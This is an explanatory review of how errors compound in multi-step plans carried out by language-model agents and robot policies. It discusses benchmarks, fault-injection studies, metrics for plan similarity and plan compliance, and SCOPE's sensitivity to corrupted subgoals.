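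Multiplying the success rates of the steps always gives the success rate of the whole chain, provided each rate is the chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. In *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026), a robot reached for an object in 95.6% of attempts, grasped it in 91.2% of those, and lifted it in 98.5% of the attempts that remained. The product is 85.8%, which matches the share of attempts that succeeded. They match because each rate counts only attempts that got past the earlier steps, so the match isn't evidence that the steps were independent. Independence also assumes that a step works as well in the chain as it does alone.

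The independence assumption fails badly in the kitchen chains of Wagh and colleagues. If three skills each succeeded 79% of the time independently, the robot would complete about 49% of the chains, but it completed only 7.6%. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* reports a smaller gap. Multiplying the robot's success rates for opening a door and for walking to a target predicts 89%, but the robot completed the sequence 71% of the time.

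Failures that tend to occur together can't explain losses this large. Suppose each of five subgoals still succeeds in 95% of runs. The whole chain then succeeds in between 75% of runs, if no two failures fall in the same run, and 95%, if all the failures fall in the same runs. Independent failures give 77%, which is close to the minimum. A much lower figure means that individual steps have become less reliable inside the chain, as they do when one skill leaves the next in an unfamiliar state.

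A long plan can fail less often when failures at its steps are correlated. In *APIFlow-Bench*, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models on simulated web services with tasks of up to 20 linked subtasks. If subtasks failed independently, the models' success rates on single subtasks would predict that they complete 41.4% of the 20-subtask chains, but they completed 74.4%. Wan and colleagues suggest that a model that can handle the early part of a service can usually handle the later part too, so failures are concentrated in certain chains.

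However, part of that gap comes from the grading. The grader checks only the final subtask and the earlier ones that subtask depends on. Half of the successful runs needed 14 or fewer tool calls for a nominal 20 subtasks, so multiplying 20 success rates overcounts the agent's chances to fail.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long. If each quarter of a long task succeeded independently at the short-task rate, the model would have completed 33.0%. The average over all ten models in the study fell less than the same calculation predicts, from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, rather than to about 34%. Long tasks can also differ from short ones in difficulty, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length.

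### One wrong argument in a tool call

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, damaged one step on purpose and followed the consequences. The agents answered requests with simulated tools for weather, calendars and medical records. In the damaged runs, software intercepted the agent's first tool call and changed one argument to a wrong but valid value. For example, a request for London's weather might become one for Manchester's, and the agent would carry on with the Manchester result.

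Gurram compared each damaged run with an undamaged run of the same task by the same model, using 1,085 pairs across seven models. A program checked the tool calls and the values in the final answer against the correct results.

| Runs compared | Pairs | Errors without the change | Errors with the change | Increase (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% | 22.0 |
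| Pairs where the damaged run's tool calls all ran without errors | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% | 44.7 |

The change lowered the agents' success score by 46% relative to their clean score across all pairs, and by 61% in the smaller group. The smaller group better shows what happens when a wrong value gets through, but Gurram selected it by what happened in the damaged runs, so the 61% describes those cases and isn't an unbiased estimate of cause and effect.

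The agents answered 516 tasks correctly without the change, but got 286 of these (55%) wrong with it. In 157 of the 286, the agent never repeated the call with the right argument, although in 152 of those it had written the correct argument itself. It also still had the user's request, so it could have noticed that the result was for the wrong city. The fault works like a subgoal with the wrong content, except that the executor has the information needed to spot it.

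The damage raised the error rate by 36.0 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 32.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and 24.6 for GPT-4.1-mini. It raised the rate by only 0.6 points for Gemini-2.0-Flash, because that model ran no tool in 165 of its 175 damaged runs and so almost never made a call that the damage could change. Gemini-2.0-Flash was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the damage.

How the answers were graded mattered just as much. On the same 1,085 pairs, a panel of three language-model judges found an increase of only 2.5 points, because they compared each answer with a task description that didn't contain the correct values. On a simple text-matching score, the agents even improved by 3.2 points. Text matching can miss this kind of error because an answer about Manchester can still share most of its words with a description of the London task.

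An earlier version of the study reported that errors spread with a probability of about 0.62. Gurram withdrew that figure after finding that the scoring method didn't measure propagation. The newer results come from old models, run with software that didn't show them which parameters each tool expects and let them give a final answer before a tool had run. These conditions raised the error rate even in undamaged runs. The experiment also changed only the first call, so it can't show whether a later mistake does less harm.

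Agents similarly neglect evidence of mistakes that arise naturally. Wang, Wen and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of systems of several language-model agents working together. The original mistake typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out runs in which an agent noticed a mistake and fixed it. A language model labeled the runs, though the researchers compared its labels with human ones for most of them.

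The same study helps explain why going back to an earlier state often isn't enough. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again.

### Earlier mistakes can make later ones more likely

Even a perfect plan can fail if the executor becomes less accurate as it goes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested execution separately from planning by giving language models the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn, it received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The words were the plan, since they determined which numbers the model had to look up.

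With one word per turn and no room for reasoning, almost all the models got the first step right. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Looking up numbers and adding pairs of numbers were each easy in isolation, but doing both while keeping track of the total was difficult.

If every step has the same independent chance *p* of success, and one mistake ruins the task, the number of steps a model can complete with probability *s* is

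*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that is 95% accurate per step has a 50% chance of completing a plan of about 14 steps. At 99% accuracy, the plan can have 69 steps, and at 99.9% it can have 693, so a small gain in accuracy can make much longer plans possible. These figures assume constant accuracy, but in the experiment accuracy fell as the turns went by.

Accuracy might fall this way because the context gets longer or because it contains the model's own mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They varied only the share of wrong answers, so the context stayed about the same length.

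Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of errors in the history rose. The score depends only on whether the model makes the correct change from its previous total, so a model that correctly adds 7 to a wrong total still gets credit. The drop therefore means that the model became more likely to make new errors, not just that it carried an old one forward. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because language models learn to continue text in the style of what came before. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but mistakes in the history still made them less accurate.

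When the Qwen3 models could reason before each answer, however, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may train models to pursue a correct result over a likely continuation. The software also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, which they suggest may have helped the models start afresh.

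Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 couldn't get beyond six.

Other remedies were less reliable. Asking models to recheck their total at every turn helped some of them at first, but it used up their context sooner, and some models made new mistakes while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked better. This suits a running total, where only the latest number matters, but an agent building an oven may need to remember that it burned the planks 50 turns ago.

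Outside this artificial task, the evidence is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs on three agent benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 48% of failures in the household game ALFWorld, 33% in the shopping test WebShop and 20% in GAIA, a test of general assistants. These are rough estimates, because an agent that repeats a bad search might be copying its earlier mistake or be unable to generate a better search.

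Some mistakes in their context can still mislead reasoning models. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one and asked for a new answer. On 21 hard competition problems, one wrong solution reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 49.7% to 36.9% and GPT-5's from 91.1% to 84.8%. Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 99.4%. Most models still did worse when the prompt said that the solution was wrong. In a number puzzle, the models' new attempts resembled the faulty one in structure.

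The two results are compatible because the tasks differ in how much of the mistake a model can reuse. A wrong total from an earlier turn doesn't show how to add the next number, so a reasoning model can ignore it. But when the context contains a wrong solution to the same problem, a model may reuse parts of the argument even after rejecting the answer. A failed plan is more like the wrong solution, so a planner that reads the old plan before writing a new one could repeat some of its errors.

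## How is robustness to a faulty plan tested?

Most tests of robustness change an agent's plan and measure how often the agent still reaches its goal. Researchers get the changed plan from a different language model or a human expert, or they deliberately damage a plan that works. Some researchers instead ask a model to pick a sound plan from a set that includes damaged ones, without having an agent carry it out.

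| Design | In the oven task | What it can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans from different models | Two language models each write a plan for the same agent | Whether the choice of planner matters |
| Expert replacement | A person rewrites the model's plan | How much the agent would gain from a better plan |
| Controlled corruption | A program moves "fire bricks" before "dig clay" in a working plan | How much harm that error does |
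| Choosing between plans | A model sees a sound plan next to damaged ones, and nobody builds an oven | Whether the model recognizes the damage |

### Plans from other models and from experts

The easiest way to get plans of varying quality is to have different language models write them, as Gu and colleagues do with STO-RL. In their SCOPE paper, Lu and colleagues report a similar comparison for ADaPT, an older hierarchical agent that queries a language model throughout each task. In TextCraft, a text-only crafting game, ADaPT succeeded 58% of the time with GPT-4o, 52% with GPT-3.5, 43% with GPT-4o mini and 0% with Claude 3 Haiku.

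The choice of model matters here, but the scores aren't enough to tell why. One model might omit steps while another puts them in an unworkable order. A score of zero may have little to do with planning, since a model also scores zero if the game can't read its replies.

*PEAR* (2025), a benchmark for agents with a separate planner and executor, pairs different planners with different executors. Most pairings scored around 65% or higher. With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the planner, the score was only about 30%, whether the executor was the same model or the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. So the planner limited the score in these pairings, but the results don't show which errors in its plans were responsible.

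Another option is to keep the executor fixed, as *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) does to compare plan formats. A planner writes one plan from the task and a screenshot of the starting web page, and the same executor then has up to 30 actions to complete the task. The executor runs at temperature 0, which makes a language model choose its most likely output, so differences in success should come from the plan. This control is useful but doesn't remove all randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that coding agents' scores still varied between identical runs at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of more than 1.5 percentage points.

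Replacing the model's plan with an expert's shows how much room there is for improvement. Lu and colleagues did this by writing subgoals for SCOPE by hand. For a birch trapdoor, the language model's subgoals were one log, six planks and one trapdoor, whereas the handwritten ones listed everything the agent should be holding after it crafted each item. SCOPE succeeded 58% of the time with the handwritten subgoals and 56% with the model's. Lu and colleagues set aside 1,000 examples for testing, and chance alone would often produce a two-point gap in a sample of that size.

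A small gap like this may occur because the model's subgoals were already good, or because the agent's performance depends little on their quality. Deliberately making the subgoals worse can show which explanation is right.

### Damaging a plan on purpose

Controlled corruption starts with a working plan and changes one thing by a known amount. Lu and colleagues replaced 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the item names in SCOPE's subgoals with the names of other items. They left the real task unchanged, so a drop in success has to come from the wrong names. With 25% of the names replaced, the success rate fell from 56% to 9%, which shows that SCOPE's performance depends on its subgoals.

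Changing 25% of the names can damage far more than 25% of the plans. If a plan has five subgoals that each name a different item, and each name has a 25% chance of being wrong, the plan is entirely correct only about 24% of the time (0.75⁵). Lu and colleagues also chose the replacements once and kept them for both training and testing, so the agent faced the same wrong names every time. Errors that vary from one plan to the next might do more or less harm.

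The part of the system that the fault damages also matters. In *Alpha*, Joy (2026) tested a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a red block and put it in a target zone. The language model Llama 3 wrote the plan in JSON, a strict text format that other software can read. One fault, called "planner-output corruption", deleted required fields from the plan or cut the text short. A validator then rejected the plan and passed on an empty one, so the robot never moved.

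The robot failed all 15 of these runs. A scripted planner succeeded in all 15, but the fault did not affect it because it passed its plan to the robot directly, without using JSON. Joy acknowledges that the test measures how sensitive the format is, rather than how well a language model reasons. The test also does not show whether a robot can tolerate a bad plan, because no bad plan reached the robot.

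Output corruption explains the whole difference between the two planners. Over 75 runs each, the scripted planner succeeded 64% of the time and the language model 44%. In the 60 runs without output corruption, both succeeded 55% of the time, and in the same runs. Someone who saw only the overall scores could conclude that language models plan badly when things go wrong.

The three levels of corruption weren't very informative either, since success was 0% at each. By Joy's formula, the lowest level should damage about 46% of plans, but all five runs at that level failed. That would happen only about 2% of the time at that rate, so the real rate of damage was probably higher. A test of tolerance would keep the JSON valid but change its meaning, for instance by telling the robot to release the block before gripping it.

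### Picking out the sound plan

*APTBench* tests whether base language models can recognize a damaged plan. Base models have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained further to act as assistants. They struggle to act as agents, but they can answer multiple-choice questions.

Its largest set of questions about whole plans comes from 489 code repositories for recent machine-learning papers. A language model extracted the steps for setting up each project from its README, the file of instructions that comes with the code. A second prompt called for two or three plans with each of three kinds of damage: a step placed before one it depends on, an essential step missing, and a harmful step added.

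The model under test sees the project's folder structure and the software it imports, and must choose the correct plan. A second set of questions, about fixing setup errors, uses the same kinds of damage. A third set is about planning a research report. It swaps, deletes or adds parts of the plan, but the added parts are irrelevant rather than harmful. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for seven of the 14 models.

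| Base model | Setting up a project (437 questions) | Fixing a setup error (147) | Planning a report (298) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.2 | 25.2 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 35.5 | 17.0 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.9 | 61.9 | 56.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.4 | 61.2 | 55.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 84.0 | 85.7 | 79.2 |
| Seed-OSS 36B | 89.2 | 83.7 | 86.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 90.2 | 82.3 | 88.3 |

The best models are right about nine times out of ten on project setup. If each question includes all six to nine damaged plans that the prompt asks for, guessing would be right 10% to 14% of the time, so Llama 3.2 3B may have done little better than guessing. Although SmolLM3 3B is nearly as large as Qwen3 4B, it scored only 27.9% on project setup, and *APTBench* attributes gaps like this mainly to training data.

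These scores combine all the kinds of damage, so they can't show whether a misordered step is harder to spot than a missing one. Another set of 243 questions comes closer to testing order alone. The model sees the start of a successful bug fix and has to choose the next step, and the wrong options are steps that the agent took later. The best score was 60.9%, from Seed-OSS 36B. But the prompts are 32,000 to 128,000 tokens long (tokens are the pieces of words that models read), and their length could explain much of the difficulty.

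The multiple-choice format may also make damaged plans easier to spot. If every damaged plan is the sound plan with one change, the sound plan resembles the other options more closely than they resemble each other. A model could use this resemblance to pick out the sound plan without understanding the project. An agent in real use usually gets a single plan and has nothing to compare it with.

An agent may also recognize a fault without acting on it. *APTBench* scores correlate well with later performance on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and more strongly than scores on general knowledge and math tests do. However, that correlation is for the whole benchmark, which includes many questions without damaged plans.

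### How far is a plan from the reference?

Researchers who corrupt a plan in a controlled way know how much they have damaged it, but when a model makes its own mistakes, they need a way to measure how far its plan departs from a reference.

One measure uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, possibly with other steps in between. Grigorev and colleagues divide its length by the length of the longer plan:

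similarity = |LCS(*S*₁, *S*₂)| / max(|*S*₁|, |*S*₂|)

Suppose the reference is "log, planks, clay, bricks, oven" and the plan being scored is "planks, log, clay, paint, oven". A longest common subsequence is "log, clay, oven", so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.60.

Grigorev and colleagues also count errors by type. They compare the two sets of actions to find missing and extra ones, and here one is missing (bricks) and one is extra (paint). For order errors, they count the positions where the two plans differ, then add one for every step by which the plan is longer than the reference. The plan with the paint has three order errors, at positions 1, 2 and 4.

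The table lists scores for this plan and three others against the same reference. A plan works if an agent can follow it from start to finish.

| Plan | Similarity | Missing | Extra | Order errors | Does it work? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| planks, log, clay, paint, oven | 3/5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | No |
| clay, log, planks, bricks, oven | 4/5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| log, planks, bricks, clay, oven | 4/5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | No |
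| planks, clay, bricks, oven | 4/5 | 1 | 0 | 4 | No |

The second plan would work, but its similarity is only 4/5 because it puts digging the clay first. The third has the same similarity and fewer order errors, even though it calls for firing the bricks before there is any clay. The fourth leaves out the log, which moves every later step up one position and produces four order errors, although the remaining steps are in the right order.

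Grigorev and colleagues tested five small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 71 household instructions and found 14 to 18 order errors per plan, more than any other type. These counts are weak evidence that small models have a particular problem with order, because the average similarity was below 0.09, meaning very few steps matched the reference. If no position matches, the number of order errors equals the length of the plan, whatever went wrong. The counts therefore don't clearly contradict the simulator results of Li and colleagues, in which missing steps were far more common than wrong orders.

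One solution is to compare each plan with every workable order and keep the best score. The clay-first plan then gets 5/5, while the scores of the three broken plans stay the same. Long tasks have too many workable orders for this, but a graph can represent them all, with an arrow from each step to the steps that need it. *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation* (2024) scores plans both as sequences and as graphs, and reports large gaps between models' scores on the two.

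Graph edit distance is the number of changes to nodes and arrows needed to turn one graph into another. Leaving the clay out of the oven graph removes one node and one arrow, for a distance of 2. In *LgTS*, Shukla, Velasquez and colleagues (2023) found that a graph of subgoals from Llama 2 had an average edit distance of 2.1 from an expert's, yet learners succeeded almost equally often with either (92% and 94%).

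### Did the agent follow the plan?

An agent can also depart from its plan while acting. Liu and colleagues, who study coding agents, score how closely an agent's behavior matches its plan on three measures and then combine them:

- **Plan phase compliance (PPC)** is the share of the plan's steps that the agent carries out at least once.
- **Plan order compliance (POC)** is the share of the plan's steps that the agent carries out in the right relative order.
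- **Plan phase fidelity (PPF)** falls when the agent does things that aren't in the plan. It is the number of different steps in the plan, divided by the number of different steps in the plan and the agent's behavior taken together.

The overall score is their geometric mean:

PC = (PPC × POC × PPF)^(1/3)

Suppose an agent receives the plan "log, planks, clay, bricks, oven" and attempts "planks, log, clay, paint, oven". It covers four of the five planned steps, so PPC is 4/5 = 0.80.

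POC uses the position at which the agent first attempts each planned step, listed in the plan's order. The agent attempts the log second, the planks first, the clay third and the oven fifth, and never attempts the bricks, so the list is 2, 1, 3, 5. The longest increasing subsequence (the longest series of numbers that keeps rising, with gaps allowed) is 1, 3, 5. It has three numbers and the plan has five steps, so POC is 3/5 = 0.60.

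The plan and the behavior together contain six different steps, because the agent added paint. PPF is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, and the overall score is

(0.80 × 0.60 × 0.83)^(1/3) ≈ 0.74

A skipped step lowers both PPC and POC, so it counts against the agent twice. An agent that skips only the bricks scores 0.86 overall, and one that fires the bricks before digging the clay scores 0.93, though neither gets an oven. An agent that harmlessly digs the clay first also scores 0.93. The score measures how closely the agent follows one particular order, so it can't replace a check of whether the task succeeded.

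### How much harm did the damage do?

Relative degradation is the share of the clean score that an agent loses when its plan is damaged:

relative degradation = 100 × (clean − corrupted) / clean

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) measures the drop in an agent's score as a fraction of its clean score, so that weak agents don't look robust merely because they have few points to lose. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% loses 25% of its clean score, while one that drops from 20% to 10% loses fewer points but 50% of its clean score. The measure becomes unstable when the clean score is very low, since a few tasks can then change it a great deal.

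SCOPE's success rate fell from 56% to 9% when a quarter of the names in its subgoals were wrong, a relative degradation of 84%. That figure doesn't show whether the agent would have done better with no plan, so Lu and colleagues trained a version to pursue the final goal directly. It succeeded 28% of the time, which means the faulty subgoals were worse than none.

The noise level at which a plan becomes worse than no plan is often the most useful number for someone deciding whether to use a planner. For SCOPE, it lies between 0% and 25% of names. Linear interpolation would put it at about 15%, but Lu and colleagues tested no levels in between.

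The break-even point depends on how much the clean plan helped. SCOPE can lose half of its clean score before it would do better without subgoals. An agent that scores 56% with a clean plan and 50% without one can lose only 11% of its clean score.

### What a sound test needs

A **no-plan baseline** is a fair comparison only if it otherwise matches the agent that uses a plan. The version of SCOPE without subgoals had the same architecture and training set-up as the part of SCOPE that carries out subgoals, so its lower score was not due to a smaller network.

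Researchers also need to **check that a new order fails**. A random shuffle or swap can leave the oven plan workable, and counting such plans as damaged would make an agent look more robust than it is. Running the new order in a simulator, with an executor that tries each step once and never departs from the plan, would identify these plans. Damage can also make the goal impossible, in which case no agent can show robustness, so Xu and colleagues use a second language model to reject altered tasks that have no solution.

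Testing at several noise levels matters because more noise doesn't always mean worse results. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) tested a language model on a puzzle called Lockbox, where the software sometimes reported the opposite of what the model's action had done. The noise was in the agent's observations, not its plan. The success rate was 23.3% with no noise, peaked at about 2.85 times that when 40% of the reports were false, and fell at higher noise levels. Testing only at 40% would have suggested that false information helps, but the improvement doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning.

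**Repeated runs** are necessary because agents' scores vary so much by chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* collected 60,000 runs by coding agents and found that a score based on one run per task could change by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on which run the researchers used. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), it takes about 9 runs of SWE-bench Verified to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain. Detecting a drop as large as SCOPE's takes far fewer runs, but many reported effects of changing a plan are only a few points. In coding tests by Liu and colleagues, for example, a small gain from reordering the plan disappeared once they excluded tasks whose results varied between identical runs.

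Finally, a test should **measure whether the agent followed the plan**. If an agent ignores the plan, damaging the plan will have little effect, and the agent will wrongly appear robust. Oota and colleagues found that general-purpose agents kept to the structure of their own declared plans in only 22–45% of runs across three benchmarks.

Scoring the agent's behavior against both the damaged plan and the original helps show whether the agent followed the error or corrected it. For example, if the damaged plan lists firing the bricks before digging the clay, an agent that follows it exactly scores 1.00 against the damaged plan and 0.93 against the original. An agent that restores the right order scores 0.93 against the damaged plan and 1.00 against the original.

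## What happens when a trained policy must follow faulty subgoals?

A trained policy that relies on its subgoals can lose most of its success when some of them are wrong. For the crafting agent SCOPE, replacing a quarter of the item names did more harm than removing the subgoals altogether. Some robot policies appear much less sensitive to faulty subgoals, but several of these act mostly on camera input and do much the same thing whatever the command.

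### How SCOPE learns to follow subgoals

SCOPE plays the crafting game TextCraft. Each game starts with a target item and a list of crafting commands, many of them irrelevant. In one sample game, the target is red wool, and the agent uses three of the 16 listed commands. The agent has to work out which ingredients it can collect and which it has to craft, and it gets a reward only for the target item.

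Lu and colleagues generated 500,000 example games with a program that follows the best recipe but takes a random action 10% of the time, to imitate a human player. GPT-5 wrote two Python functions based on 50 of these games. One splits a game into subgoals by working back from the target item through the recipes and listing ingredients before the things they make. The other checks whether the agent's inventory satisfies a subgoal. Two small networks, the manager and the employee, then learn from the resulting subgoals and play the game without further use of GPT-5.

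The function sorts the ingredients first, so it is unlikely to misorder steps, but it can still get quantities wrong. The birch trapdoor plan lists one log before the six planks, but one log makes only four planks. The employee can still recover by fetching a second log while it works on the planks.

The employee first learns by imitation. Training minimizes

−Σ log π(*a* | *s*, *g*, *I*)

which raises the probability of the action *a* that the example player took, given the inventory *s*, the current subgoal *g* and the list of crafting commands *I*. The employee then practices in a simulated copy of the game. When it reaches a subgoal in time, training reinforces the actions that got it there, with less weight on each action if the attempt was long.

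The manager is trained in the same two stages, but it produces subgoals instead of moves. It first learns to reproduce the subgoals from the example games, then practices with the trained employee carrying out the subgoals it sets. If the employee can't reach a subgoal within the step limit, the simulated game returns to where it was before that subgoal was set. Training reinforces only the subgoals from games that end with the target item, so the manager can learn to avoid subgoals that seem reasonable but are too hard for this employee.

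In the red wool game, the manager first asks for red dye. The employee collects some string that it doesn't need yet, then a beetroot, and makes the dye. The manager then asks for red dye and white wool together, and finally for red wool. The employee wins the game, but it collects ten pieces of string in total for a recipe that takes four.

### Vague subgoals and wrong subgoals

Lu and colleagues trained several versions of SCOPE with better, worse or no subgoals.

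| Version of SCOPE | Games won |
| --- | --- |
| Handwritten subgoals | 58% |
| Language model's subgoals | 56% |
| No subgoals | 28% |
| Fixed list of handwritten subgoals, no manager | 24% |
| Language model's subgoals, 25% of item names replaced | 9% |
| Language model's subgoals, all item names replaced | 2% |

Lu and colleagues also made the subgoals vaguer by removing the quantities, so that "six planks" became "planks". The agent won fewer games this way, and fewer still with no subgoals at all, which they treat as the extreme case of vagueness. Using wrong names in the subgoals was far more damaging.

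Lu and colleagues conclude that subgoals can be imprecise as long as they match what the task needs. But the comparison is somewhat uneven, because an agent can always satisfy "planks", and doing so is usually progress, whereas a replaced name might refer to an item that is useless or that the agent can't obtain in that game. If the agent can't obtain the item, it keeps trying until it reaches the step limit. The test doesn't distinguish the harm of pursuing useless items from the harm of getting stuck.

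A rough calculation gives a sense of how bad 9% is. Suppose that a plan has three subgoals, as the birch trapdoor's does, that each has a 75% chance of keeping its correct name, and that one wrong name ruins the game. The agent should then win

0.56 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.24, or 24% of games.

This calculation is only a rough guide because recipes vary in length. GPT-5's plan for a crossbow has six subgoals, and the same calculation for six gives 10%. But long recipes probably fail more often even with the right names, so they probably make up little of the original 56%. The calculation also assumes that wrong names occur independently, but replacing one common name, such as "planks", would spoil a large share of plans.

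The biggest problem is the assumption that correctly named subgoals work as well as before. With a quarter of the names replaced, the employee reached only 29% of its subgoals. If the original 56% came from three independent subgoals, each must have succeeded about 82% of the time, and replacing a quarter of the names should leave about 62% if the other subgoals were unaffected. Some of the shortfall may come from how failures are counted, since a manager that repeats an unreachable order could add a failure each time. But failed subgoals probably also make the others harder to reach. Lu and colleagues observed that the employee makes most of its mistakes when it starts from an unusual inventory, and a failed subgoal tends to leave it with one.

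Training on the wrong names may have caused further damage. Because the replacements never changed, the agent could in principle have learned that, say, "red dye" means planks. But Lu and colleagues left the completion check unchanged, so it still required actual red dye, and an employee that learned this meaning and made planks would get no credit during practice. With every name replaced, the employee reached 5% of its subgoals and the agent won 2% of its games.

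### A correct list can fail too

The fixed list in the table contains no wrong names. Lu and colleagues took subgoals from successful games, using the same method as for the handwritten subgoals, and gave them to the trained employee one after another. They label this version as lacking the manager's final training stage, but their description makes clear that it has no manager. It won 24% of games, compared with 58% with a manager.

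The employee therefore caused a large loss even though every subgoal was achievable. It sometimes tried to collect things it had to craft, or used commands that weren't on the list. With a fixed list, one such failure was usually enough to lose the game. The score is four points below the 28% for no subgoals, but that gap is too small to mean much.

The list may also have included subgoals the task didn't require. The handwritten subgoals copy the player's whole inventory, and the players sometimes picked things up at random. In one example game, the player collects three units of bone meal on the way to making a pink banner, which doesn't need any. A list copied from that game would make the policy collect bone meal too. The unnecessary step is harmless, except that it gives an unreliable policy another chance to fail.

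A manager chooses each subgoal during the game after seeing the current inventory, and it learns during training which subgoals this employee can handle. The fixed list removes both advantages, so we can't tell from the 24% which matters more. Testing a manager that had only copied the example subgoals, without practicing with the employee, would help separate their effects. Lu and colleagues report that the manager's success rate rose steadily during that practice, which suggests that learning the employee's limits accounts for at least part of the difference.

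Better execution also helps. When Lu and colleagues tested partly trained employees, each gain in subgoal success increased games won by more than the previous gain did, as expected when success rates compound.

Robots can also fail a correct command simply because the controller doesn't recognize an object it names. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* (2026) describes a planner that correctly told a robot to grasp a screw. The controller didn't recognize the screw and grasped another object every time. A better plan wouldn't have fixed this, although the failure looks the same from the outside as one caused by a subgoal with the wrong content. The planner needed to express the same step differently, such as by telling the arm to move up and left.

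### Noise in subgoals that aren't words

SCOPE's corruption test affects both what the agent learns and the subgoals it receives during the game. In *Chain-of-Goals Hierarchical Policy for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, Choi, Lee and Seo (2026) corrupted an agent's subgoals only after training. Their test involves no language model. The agent learns from recorded data, and each subgoal is a string of numbers that encodes a future state, such as a position further along a maze.

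Given the current state and the final goal, the agent uses one network to generate a chain of subgoals, from farthest to nearest, and then an action. The baseline is Hierarchical Implicit Q-Learning (HIQL), an older method in which one network picks a single subgoal and another acts on it.

At test time, Choi and colleagues added Gaussian noise (random shifts that are usually small) to the subgoals of both agents. In the antmaze-giant task, a simulated four-legged robot crosses a large maze. In cube-double, a robot arm moves two blocks into place.

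| Task | Agent | Success without noise | Success with noise | Relative degradation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| antmaze-giant | Chain-of-Goals | 78% | 73% | 6% |
| antmaze-giant | HIQL | 65% | 33% | 49% |
| cube-double | Chain-of-Goals | 54% | 53% | 2% |
| cube-double | HIQL | 2% | 1% | Too few successes to judge |

Only the maze gives a useful comparison, because HIQL almost never succeeds at cube-double even with clean subgoals. In the maze, noise halved HIQL's score but lowered Chain-of-Goals' score by only five points, which is less than the usual variation between its training runs.

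Choi and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in what each agent can see when it chooses an action. HIQL's acting network works from the current state *s* and one subgoal *z*, while the Chain-of-Goals network also has the final goal *g* and the rest of the chain:

HIQL: π(*a* | *s*, *z*)

Chain-of-Goals: π(*a* | *s*, *g*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₕ)

If the nearest subgoal is slightly off, HIQL has no other information to correct it with, while the Chain-of-Goals agent still has information about the direction of the exit.

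The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The two agents differ in several other ways, and if they encode subgoals differently, the same amount of noise could distort HIQL's subgoals much more. Choi and colleagues built a version of their agent with a separate acting network, and its success rate fell to 56% in the maze and 3% on the cubes. They tested this version without noise, so the result shows that the single network performs better but doesn't show whether it tolerates errors better.

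Another possibility is that the trained agent relies mainly on the final goal and makes little use of its subgoals. Versions that generated no subgoals did poorly in the mazes, so subgoals do help, but the benefit could come mostly during training. Adding Gaussian noise to the subgoals can't settle this because it usually leaves them close to the correct positions. A stronger test would give the agent subgoals that lead down the wrong corridor.

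### Wrong subtask instructions for robots

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this stronger kind in *HiVLA*, using a simulated two-armed robot. The planner, a model that reads text and images, writes a short instruction for each step, such as picking up a particular block, and draws a box around the object. A separate controller gets the instruction, a close-up of the boxed area, and a view of the whole scene. Yang and colleagues corrupted the instructions, the boxes or both, and measured average success over nine tasks.

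| Share corrupted | Wrong instructions | Wrong boxes | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 20% | 69.3% | 78.5% | 62.0% |
| 40% | 49.3% | 74.0% | 42.5% |
| 60% | 36.0% | 70.8% | 33.3% |
| 80% | 24.3% | 59.8% | 23.0% |
| 100% | 12.0% | 57.0% | 17.3% |

The controller clearly acts on its instructions, since success drops to 12% when all of them are wrong. Wrong boxes reduce success much less, probably because the controller can still find the object in the wider view. Nothing else in its input can make up for a wrong instruction.

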